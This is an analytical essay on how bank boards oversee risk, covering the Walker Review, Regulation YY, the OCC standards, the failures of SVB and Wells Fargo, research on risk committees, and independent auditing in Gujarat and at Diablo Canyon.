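Banks in the same country, under the same regulator, fared very differently in the crisis. Walker concluded that only differences in how they were run could fully explain this, but that goes too far because banks also differed in their luck and their lines of business. He is more convincing when he argues that executives should present a proposal and the other directors should challenge it before the board decides. On many boards, the challenge seems never to have happened.

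At many banks, the audit committee had also overseen risk. An audit committee's work is mostly backward-looking, since it checks the accounts and whether staff followed the board's policies, and new accounting standards had added to its load. But the worst failures had less to do with auditing than with poor information, poor analytical tools and poor judgement about how market events would affect the bank. If buyers suddenly disappear from a market, a bank can be ruined between two audits. The Walker Review therefore recommended that the largest listed banks and life insurers set up a separate risk committee to look ahead.

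He wanted the committee to have a non-executive chair and a non-executive majority. He thought the chief executive need not attend, because directors might talk more freely without the chief executive's "sometimes dominating presence". The committee and the board should understand what would cause the bank to fail. If a proposed product left them "uncomprehending or undecided", the bank should delay or abandon it. This is a good rule for any overseer, because it makes the people who want to go ahead responsible for explaining the risk.

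The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales warned that boards might leave too much discussion of risk to a committee. Walker agreed that the whole board must remain responsible, and gave the committee an advisory role.

Walker concluded that boards had failed much more through their behaviour than through their organisation. A new committee is an organisational change that gives directors a time and place to challenge executives but can't make them do it. He accepted this and put more weight on who the directors were and how much time they gave. He wanted several non-executives at a major bank to commit at least 30 to 36 days a year. He also preferred financial experience and an independent mind to "lesser experience and formal independence".

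### Section 165(h) and Regulation YY

The US rule relies more on formal tests. In 2010, section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required the Federal Reserve to make bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) set up risk committees. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2013) notes that the requirement originally applied to publicly traded companies with at least $10 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

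The Federal Reserve put the law into effect through Regulation YY. Since its revision in 2019, the regulation has covered holding companies with average assets of $50 billion or more, whether or not they are publicly traded. Companies with $100 billion or more face almost identical committee requirements, but their committees must also oversee liquidity risk, the danger that a bank will run out of cash to meet its obligations.

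Under both versions, the committee must:

- have a written charter approved by the full board;
- deal only with risk, and report directly to the full board;
- meet at least once a quarter and keep full records, including of its decisions;
- review a report from the chief risk officer at least once a quarter;
- include at least one person with experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms.

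The risk committee's chair must not be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the past three years. The chair also must not be an immediate family member of anyone who is, or was during that period, one of its executive officers. In addition, the chair must qualify as independent under stock exchange standards, which also cover payments and business dealings between a director and the company.

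Section 165(h) let the Federal Reserve decide how many committee members must be independent, and it required only one, the chair. The member with risk experience can be someone else, including one of the bank's own executives. A committee could therefore comply with a chair who has never managed financial risk, even if the only member able to scrutinize the executives' figures is an executive.

Few committees are likely to be that weak, because US stock exchanges generally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. But Regulation YY would allow such a committee, and requiring a majority of independent members would not burden most banks.

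The three-year test would also let a retired chief executive eventually chair the committee and review policies he had introduced. It covers only the past, so a chair who hopes for a job at the bank can still qualify. At Millstone, by contrast, Little Harbor accepted a 12-month bar on future work.

A company whose average assets reach $50 billion has until the first day of the ninth quarter afterwards, or about two years, to set up its risk committee. This is generous, since rapid growth is a risk and a bank can change a great deal in two years.

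### The chief risk officer's two reporting lines

Directors who meet four times a year depend on the chief risk officer to measure and report a bank's risks. This executive works separately from the business units that take those risks. Under Regulation YY, the officer oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, monitors whether staff keep to them, and tests the company's controls.

The chief risk officer must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. If the officer reported only to the chief executive, the chief executive might soften bad news before it reached the directors. An officer who reported only to the committee might not hear about a new business until the bank had entered it, and would have less influence over the people running it. The reporting line to the chief executive is probably stronger, because the officer may see the chief executive every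 day and the committee only once a quarter.

The Federal Reserve also makes the officer responsible for reporting weaknesses in risk management and resolving them promptly. An officer who reports an old weakness is admitting that he hasn't fixed it, which gives him a reason to play it down.

The way a chief risk officer is paid can do more harm than an awkward job description. Suppose her bonus is 0.1 per cent of the bank's annual profit, and she is considering a trading limit that would reduce this year's profit by $200 million. The limit would cut her bonus by $200,000, but the loss it is meant to prevent may come years later or never. Regulation YY requires the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, which should rule out such a bonus. But it doesn't specify who must approve her pay or who may dismiss her.

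Walker recommended that a bank need its board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer, and that the chairman of the board or of its pay committee approve the officer's pay. Royal Bank of Scotland, which the British government had rescued a year earlier, supported both ideas. Walker also wanted the officer to be able to veto a new product or transaction that exceeded the board's risk tolerance, a power that Regulation YY does not give.

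Paul Moore and the lawyer Peter Hamilton thought Walker should have gone further. Moore had been head of regulatory risk at HBOS, another British bank that needed rescuing, and said it had dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast. He and Hamilton proposed that risk, compliance and audit staff report to a dedicated non-executive director instead of to executives. That director and the heads of the three functions would meet the regulator at least four times a year.

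Walker replied that such suggestions seemed to come from "very specific circumstances". He thought a worried risk officer should go to the chairman of the risk committee or the board, and to the regulator only if the chairman ignored the problem. He had a point about keeping risk staff close to the business, because they learn a lot there. But regular meetings with the regulator would have been worth adopting, because if officers speak to the regulator only in an emergency, the first call looks like a betrayal and many will put it off.

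### The OCC's heightened standards

A large US banking group usually must follow a second set of rules. Regulation YY applies to the parent company, but its largest subsidiaries are often national banks, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises. In 2014 the OCC adopted "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These are formally guidelines, but the OCC can take enforcement action under them.

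The OCC's standards give risk staff more protection than Regulation YY does. Under them, the board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk executive's (the OCC's term) appointment, removal and annual pay. The executive should have unrestricted access to the board, and nobody who runs a front-line unit, such as one that earns revenue, should oversee risk staff.

Risk staff should also tell the board or its committee when they disagree significantly with the chief executive about a risk, or when the chief executive isn't following the bank's risk rules. This is probably the most useful provision in the standards, because directors then have to hear about disagreements that could otherwise stay private. A drug company that rejects its monitoring board's advice has no comparable duty to tell anyone above it. The provision still depends on the courage of people who work for the chief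 executive, but having a rule makes it easier for them to speak up.

The bank should also have procedures for telling the OCC when a unit breaches a risk limit, depending on how serious the breach is, and for explaining in writing how it will resolve it. This achieves some of what Moore wanted, since the regulator learns of breaches without anyone having to become a whistleblower.

The standards are weaker on the independence of directors. Only two members of the whole board need to be independent, under tests much like those Regulation YY applies to the risk committee's chair. The standards also do not require a risk committee, since the full board may do the work itself.

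### Stricter membership and personal liability in Britain

Since 2014, EU law has required significant banks to have a risk committee made up entirely of directors with no executive role. Britain applied the rule while it was an EU member and kept it after leaving. This is stricter than Regulation YY, although a non-executive isn't necessarily independent. A former executive or a large shareholder's representative, for example, may have reasons to go along with management.

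| | Regulation YY | OCC standards | EU and UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Parent companies with at least $50 billion in assets | National banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Banks considered significant |
| Minimum independence | The risk committee's chair | Two members of the full board | No executives on the risk committee |
| Approval to dismiss the head of risk | Not specified | Board or its risk committee | Board, in its supervisory role |
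| Control of that person's pay | Must suit objective assessment of risk | Board or its risk committee approves it | Pay committee oversees it |

Britain also makes the committee's chair personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, regulators must approve the chair before he or she takes up the post, and a written statement sets out the chair's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the chair for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

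Parliament planned to make senior managers prove they had acted reasonably but dropped the idea in 2016, so the regulator has to prove they acted unreasonably. A chair who asked sensible questions and received false answers should therefore be safe from penalty.

When ten people share responsibility for a decision, each can blame the other nine. The British rule solves this problem by making the committee's chair personally responsible, which gives the chair a strong reason to insist on good information. The GSK agreement dealt with it by making every director sign a yearly statement. The British rule may put off capable candidates or encourage a chair to collect paperwork as a defence. Those are real drawbacks, but a director unwilling to answer for the committee's work is probably the wrong person to lead it. US regulators can penalise bank directors too, but neither Regulation YY nor the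 heightened standards give the committee's chair a personal duty of this kind.

### The objection that directors became managers

The Federal Reserve's first draft of Regulation YY gave directors far more duties than the final version. Gibson Dunn called the draft far more prescriptive than traditional bank regulation and listed six liquidity tasks that the risk committee would have had to perform every quarter. One was approving the size and make-up of the bank's liquidity buffer, the cash and easily sold assets it keeps for emergencies. The committee would also have had to approve the liquidity costs and risks of each significant new product before the bank could offer it.

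Critics argued that the federal requirements displaced state company law. In the United States, directors' duties come mainly from the state where a company is incorporated. Delaware, the most popular choice for large companies, lets directors leave managers to run the business and rely in good faith on their reports. A federal list of tasks that directors must perform themselves takes away some of that freedom.

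The critics also argued that directors who approve liquidity limits every quarter are managing the bank. If those limits prove too loose, the directors will be judging their own decision. Internal auditors stay out of management decisions for the same reason.

The Federal Reserve described its draft as a "core set of concrete rules" to complement its existing supervision. The final rule, issued in 2014, kept the required committee but moved much of the detailed work to senior management, including approving new products and setting liquidity limits. According to the Federal Reserve, the board of a company with $100 billion or more in assets must still approve, at least once a year, how much liquidity risk the company may take, and must review at least twice a year whether the company is staying within that level.

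The OCC changed its draft in a similar way. It had proposed that directors "ensure" that the bank had an effective system for managing risk, which critics read as a guarantee. Under the final standards, directors should "require management" to establish one, and may rely on reports from risk staff and auditors.

These changes addressed the complaint about managing the bank. The argument from state law was weaker, because state company law mainly governs what directors owe the company and its shareholders, while the federal rules also protect depositors and taxpayers, who don't elect the board. Congress had also required large banks to have risk committees in section 165(h).

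### The proposal to exempt most large banks

The OCC has since accepted much of the critics' case. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). It complained that the standards gave boards "an expansive administrative role" and said examiners should concentrate on risks likely to cause serious financial losses. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, but it expected to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

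In the proposal, the OCC also asks whether it should abolish the standards, and whether to change or drop the requirement for two independent directors. Comments were due by 2 March 2026. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which run to 2 December, include no final version, so the $50 billion threshold still appears to be in force.

The worry about paperwork is reasonable. Jeremy Newell, quoted in the Federal Register notice, told Congress after the bank failures of 2023 that supervisors had become overwhelmingly focused on processes instead of banks' financial condition. An examiner who spends a week checking whether the board reviewed a policy on schedule has less time to assess whether the bank could survive a rise in interest rates.

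Most of the exempted banks would probably keep a risk committee, because Regulation YY would still apply to their parent companies. But they would no longer have to follow the requirements in the standards that Regulation YY lacks, such as board approval of the risk chief's pay and dismissal, and the duty to report serious disagreements with the chief executive. These requirements create little paperwork, since a board needs to set one executive's pay only once a year. The OCC asked whether any of the standards should still apply to the exempted banks, and it should keep these requirements.

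## Silicon Valley Bank, Wells Fargo and the evidence on risk committees

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a board risk committee of the kind US rules require, but still failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve limited the growth of Wells Fargo, a much larger bank, for more than seven years to enforce its demands for better oversight. Researchers have also compared many banks to see whether risk committees and chief risk officers affect risk.

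### How SVB failed

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as customers deposited the money they had raised. By the end of 2022, 94 per cent of its deposits had no government insurance, compared with 41 per cent at other large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Customers with uninsured deposits had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

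The bank put much of the money into mortgage bonds that would pay a fixed rate for ten years or more. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. Bankers estimate the loss from a bond's duration, a measure of the average wait for its payments. The bonds SVB planned to hold until they matured had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point in rates would reduce their value by roughly 6 per cent. Accounting rules let SVB leave those losses off its balance sheet as long as it did not have to sell the bonds.

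Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, together about 85 per cent of its deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

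### What the risk committee was told

The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure in April 2023. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges. They blamed the Federal Reserve as well as the bank, which makes the review more credible than most self-assessments.

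The clearest warning came from economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. Analysts estimate how much it would fall if interest rates jumped. SVB set a limit on that estimated loss and breached it on and off from 2017.

SVB's risk committee received reports of these breaches, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* found no evidence that the full board knew about them. The board's statement of how much interest-rate risk it would accept did not use the measure. It relied on a forecast of the next year's interest income if rates gradually fell by one percentage point, so it directed the board's attention to falling rates, although rising rates ruined the bank.

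In April 2022 SVB's management dealt with the breaches by raising its estimate of the duration of the bank's deposits, which depends on how long customers are likely to leave their money in place. If customers will stay for years at low interest, rising rates make their deposits more valuable to the bank, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

A simplified bank shows how much this can matter. It has $100 billion of assets with a duration of five years, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of equity, and rates rise by one point:

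| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offsetting gain on deposits | Loss of equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion (40%) |
| 4 years | $5.0 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.3 billion (17%) |

If the bank's limit were 25 per cent, the new assumption would end the breach without the bank selling any bonds. SVB based its change on a consultant's study and in-house analysis, which the Federal Reserve considered poor support. The bank had little historical data on its newest deposits, and customers usually withdraw money sooner when interest rates rise. The measure soon breached its limit again.

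Management did something similar with the stress test for cash. In August 2022 the test showed that SVB would be about $18 billion short after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October management changed the test's methods, which reduced the estimated need by about $13 billion. It also began arranging more borrowing, but had not finished when the run began.

A director doesn't need to be an expert in bond mathematics to ask whether a risk has fallen or only the estimate has changed. A risk committee could require management to report every important measure under both the old and new assumptions for a year after any change in assumptions.

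### Inexperienced directors and an absent risk officer

In a letter dated 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator told SVB's directors that their oversight was inadequate. They said the board lacked members who had managed risk at a large financial institution. Taken literally, this means the risk committee did not meet Regulation YY, which requires at least one such member. The regulators also called reports to the committee limited and inconsistent, and criticised directors for not pressing management for better ones.

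Fortune (2023) reports that the committee was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the chief risk officer. But the supervisors found that it had not met the risk officer without other managers present and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge her performance. A risk officer whose standing with the board depends on the chief executive's opinion will find it hard to report that the chief executive is taking too much risk.

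SVB's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, left the post in April 2022, and the bank did not fill it until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, did the job. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021, according to Banking Dive. The extra meetings suggest that directors were worried, but the bank still did not reduce its risk enough.

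The vacancy probably did less harm than it might seem, because SVB had bought most of the troublesome bonds in 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. She left after supervisors and the bank both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size, so the vacancy was partly the result of overdue scrutiny. But between March and July 2022 the bank removed its hedges, contracts that would have paid out as rates rose, and for most of that period it had no chief risk officer to object.

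Pay worked against caution too. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and the share price, and included no measure of risk.

### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings about its safety when it failed, roughly three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Supervisors had found many problems but were slow to make the bank fix them.

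Supervisors rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly recording weaknesses in how it managed risk. They issued six findings on cash and withdrawals in November 2021 and three on governance in May 2022, but did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to specific fixes, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They also chose not to cite SVB for having no chief risk officer, because it was looking for one.

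The review gives several reasons for the delay. SVB was profitable, and its risks had not yet caused losses. Supervisors wanted more evidence and agreement among themselves. Staff also said that, after a 2018 policy change, they were pressed to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. In 2022, one SVB director told supervisors that controls always lag growth, which is a poor excuse for a bank that had tripled in size.

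The SVB case partly supports critics who want examiners to spend less time on governance and more on financial risk. Supervisors postponed an examination of the bank's interest-rate risk until late 2023 so they could examine governance and cash first. On 4 December 2026, ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC sues former SVB execs over bank closure* (2025) carried a notice that regulators had revised their main rating system to concentrate on risks that would materially affect a bank's finances. Under the revised system, supervisors might have examined SVB's interest-rate risk sooner. But SVB's governance problems were visible years before its finances looked weak, and examiners who wait for financial harm may again act too late.

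### The lawsuits

On 16 January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and took over the failed bank, sued 17 of SVB's former executives and directors. It accused them of gross negligence and of ignoring repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025* (Coates, 2026) lists one FDIC lawsuit against directors and officers at the end of that year, presumably this one. The case appears to be still pending, without a verdict.

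SVB's former parent company had about $2 billion on deposit at the bank, and in a related case the trust that took over its claims sued the FDIC to recover $1.71 billion. The FDIC replied that the parent had helped cause much larger losses. After a three-week trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC on 28 August 2026 (Legge, *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*).

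The judge accepted expert testimony that SVB would have avoided at least $4.52 billion in losses by keeping to prudent limits. The expert assumed that the bank would not have bought a further $32.7 billion of long-term bonds in the first nine months of 2021, while it was in breach. The judge also found that members of the risk committee, among others, knew of the continuous breaches and failed to challenge management effectively. The judge said that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role.

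According to this ruling, the risk committee knew that the bank was breaking its own limit, but it did not make managers stop buying bonds or produce the repair plan that the bank's policy required. The committee's inaction therefore can't be explained by a lack of information from management, though a reader of the Federal Reserve's review might conclude that this was why directors failed to act, and it may be true of the full board.

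The ruling does not make any director pay, because the directors were not defendants in the trust's case. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026), Freeman held in February 2026 that officers could be liable for ordinary negligence, whereas California's business judgment rule gives directors more protection. British regulators, by contrast, can penalise the chair of a bank's risk committee even if the bank has not failed.

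### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank was also to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year.

To have the limit removed, Wells Fargo had to improve its board's oversight and its company-wide risk management, and have an outside reviewer examine the work. The Federal Reserve then made its own assessment and lifted the limit on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, by which time the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that its improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

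Splitting the release into two stages was sensible because a bank can write new policies and appoint new committees fairly quickly, but finding out whether they work takes longer. Wells Fargo was free to grow again before the oversight ended, so the Federal Reserve could watch how it behaved under renewed pressure to expand. At Millstone, the NRC lifted its order while the company was still preparing to restart a reactor and reorganise its management.

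The limit on Wells Fargo's assets was expensive. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. If it had grown as fast as the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets by early 2025. At a return of 1 per cent a year, those assets would have earned about $3.6 billion annually. This estimate is rough, since the bank might have grown more slowly for other reasons. When the limit ended, its shares rose sharply and it announced a special award for employees.

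A growth limit costs a bank more the longer it delays, so managers can't pay once and move on, as they can with a fine. The regulator can also impose it without closing the bank or cutting off its customers, which makes the threat more believable than the threat to exclude a large drug company from Medicare. The limit can still hurt customers, because a bank that can't grow may lend less.

The work took seven years partly because the order covered so much. Wells Fargo (2025) describes wide-ranging requirements on the board, compliance and operational risk (the danger of losses from failed processes or misconduct). The bank was also working through orders from other regulators. When the last part of the Federal Reserve's order ended, Wells Fargo had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time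 in 15 Years* (2026). The order also made release depend on results and outside review instead of a date, so weak early work did not free the bank. The Federal Reserve probably had little reason to hurry, since another scandal after release would have embarrassed it.

Critics in Congress thought even seven years was too short. A letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed later penalties and accusations against the bank, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. The public can't easily judge who is right, because the Federal Reserve appears not to have published the outside reviews.

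The Wells Fargo case is strong evidence that a costly sanction can keep a bank working on its governance for years, but weaker evidence about risk committees, because the bank also changed its chief executive, many directors and its controls.

According to its own review, the Federal Reserve could have been tougher on SVB too, by seeking an enforcement action in 2022 to restrain the bank's risk-taking or make it hire an independent reviewer. A growth limit would have been little use by then, because the bank had already bought the bonds and its deposits were falling. A limit in 2020 might have saved the bank, but supervisors still rated its management satisfactory at that time. The Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's growth after a public scandal, whereas SVB had excellent profits and its weaknesses were only on paper.

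### Do banks with strong risk functions lose less?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored the strength of the risk function at just over 70 large listed US bank holding companies each year from 1995 to 2010. Banks scored higher if they had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior and well-paid executive, and if the board's risk committee had an experienced independent member and met often.

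Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk functions, which would make those functions look more effective than they are. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 2 per cent of their assets in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose 6 per cent. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones have strong risk functions, which have no effect on losses. Banks with strong functions would still lose 2.8 per cent on average and the others 5.2 per cent, so the functions would seem to cut losses nearly in half.

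Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time. If a bank has always been cautious, its caution can't explain why its risk fell after its score rose. But a bank's attitude can change. A new chief executive who dislikes risk may promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest loans in the same year, and the resulting fall in risk would look like an effect of the promotion. The bias can also run the other way, since a bank that has just had a scare may strengthen its risk function while its risk is still high.

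A legal requirement offers a better test, because it makes banks set up committees whether they are cautious or not. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the requirements of the Dodd-Frank Act. They compared changes in risk at banks that had to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer with changes at banks that did not, so that a decline shared by both groups would not be attributed to the new committee or officer. They also compared banks just above and just below the law's size thresholds, originally $10 billion for a committee and $50 billion for a chief risk officer, because these banks should otherwise be similar. They found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on risk.

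*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) also found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average, and argues that it shouldn't be expected to. Many large, complex banks had set one up before the law required it, and a committee's job is to keep risk near the level the board wants, which may be high. A bank that measures its risks better might even decide that it can safely take on more. This fairly describes what a committee does for shareholders, but Congress required committees in order to protect the public, and a committee that leaves risk unchanged is disappointing by that standard.

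The studies of the legal requirement also have weaknesses. Other rules, including stress tests, took effect at $10 billion too, so comparing banks above and below that size doesn't fully isolate the committee's effect. Banks near the threshold are fairly simple, and a committee probably matters less there than at a bank like SVB. Bank failures are also rare, which makes an effect on them hard to detect. If committees halved the yearly chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, 50 banks observed for five years would have about one failure instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be luck. A study that finds no effect on ordinary measures of risk can't rule out that committees make failure less likely.

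### Formality or missing conditions

This evidence could mean that risk committees are formalities, which banks set up to satisfy a rule and then ignore. It could also mean that they work, but only if their members have expertise and good information and a supervisor is willing to back them.

The second reading makes the two kinds of study easier to reconcile. Ellul and Yerramilli used an index to measure the strength of a bank's risk function, and much of it reflected the chief risk officer's rank and pay. The later studies measured the effects of laws that made banks create a committee or a post, which might be strong or weak. A law can require meetings, but it can't easily give the risk officer influence. SVB's 18 meetings in 2022 would have raised its score on the one part of the index that counts meetings.

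However, financial expertise on the board may not make a bank safer. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may not have caused the risk, because shareholders of a bank that takes more risk may choose directors who understand complicated bets. But the finding counts against the idea that adding a former banker to the risk committee would have been enough at SVB.

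The second reading is also flawed, because after a bank collapses somebody can always find a missing condition to excuse the failure. SVB is a useful test because its risk committee knew the most important fact, that the bank had repeatedly breached the limit. The committee lacked experience, and supervisors were slow to back up their own findings, but knowing about the breaches was not enough to make directors act.

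The second reading is still more likely, but consequences seem to matter more than either expertise or information. Wells Fargo kept working on its governance for years because it could not grow until it had finished. At SVB, managers could exceed a limit for years, change the assumption behind it and still collect their bonuses. If breaching the limit had automatically stopped new purchases of long-term bonds, enforcing it would have depended less on the directors' courage.

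The OCC's proposal to exempt most large banks from its heightened standards could provide a better test. If it takes effect, researchers could compare banks that keep the standards' protections for risk staff with banks that drop them, though cautious banks will again be the most likely to keep them.

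## Who appoints and pays the overseer

The best evidence on what happens when a company no longer picks the people who judge it comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists randomly selected half of the factories they studied and changed who chose and paid the pollution auditor there. Because the selection was random, they avoided a problem in studies of banks, where researchers can mistake a bank's own caution for the effect of its oversight.

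### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. The rules sensibly barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

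*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system was largely corrupt. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800, so auditors presumably skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists left 240 under the usual system and made four changes for the other 233:

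- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

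Late in the second year the colleges also rechecked some factories audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as meeting the limit on airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

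Under the new terms, false readings of this kind fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of the total. The fall was not due to better auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and these firms reported more violations at the factories that had not chosen them. Defenders of clinical trial monitoring boards rely on the members' good character, but in Gujarat the same firms were much more honest under the new terms.

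### Where emissions fell

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at both groups of factories. Those under the new terms polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily be due to chance. A few very dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the average difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

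The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. These factories were also the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened a factory with closure or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a penalty.

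### Which change did the work

The experiment applied random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses together to every factory in the treatment group, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks can still invent readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work, which counteracts the rechecks. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

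The experiment did not randomly assign the separate parts of the new terms, so its data offer only clues about what each part did. Auditors on the new terms reported more pollution from the start, before accuracy affected their pay, and their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories that still chose and paid them. This suggests that random rechecks can do some good even when the company still chooses its overseer. The experiment does not prove that central payment is enough.

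More honest auditing could not help with the roughly three in ten factories in each group that filed no audit. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. They estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### California's committee at Diablo Canyon

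In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. California has had something close to an exception since 1988 for a single nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, which Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owns and runs. That year the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity rates, created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee as part of a settlement over the plant's costs.

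Under California's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1*, the governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's energy commission each appoint one of the three members of the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. They choose from a list drawn up by the president of the utilities commission. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) bars anyone who received $500 or more from PG&E in the year before joining or has $2,000 or more invested in the company. It also bars anyone who has testified for or against PG&E in proceedings over the plant, which excludes partisans but also some of the people who know the plant best.

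Electricity customers pay for the committee. PG&E long recovered the cost through its own rates, and for 2026–27 most of the money comes from a charge that customers of other suppliers also pay, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5460* (2026). The charter set a basic budget of $673,077 for 1996, rising by 1.5 per cent a year, so PG&E can't cut it after a critical report. PG&E proposes the members' pay each year, but the commission sets it.

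Members of California's independently appointed committee receive $10,800 a year plus $270 an hour for meetings and for other work beyond 40 hours. PG&E pays the outside consultants on its own safety committee, mostly retired nuclear executives, $250 to $300 an hour, so the hourly rates are about the same.

State appointment creates different conflicts. Governor Gavin Newsom persuaded the legislature to lend PG&E $1.4 billion to keep the plant open, and the governor appoints one of the people who judge its safety. Dividing the appointments among three officials limits this problem. Familiarity is harder to avoid, because few people are qualified. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that by 2023 the three members had worked together for more than 15 years. When the seat filled by the governor came up for appointment in 2026, only Per Peterson, who had served since 2004, and one other person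 applied. The commission found that neither had a conflict of interest.

### Good access but no power to enforce

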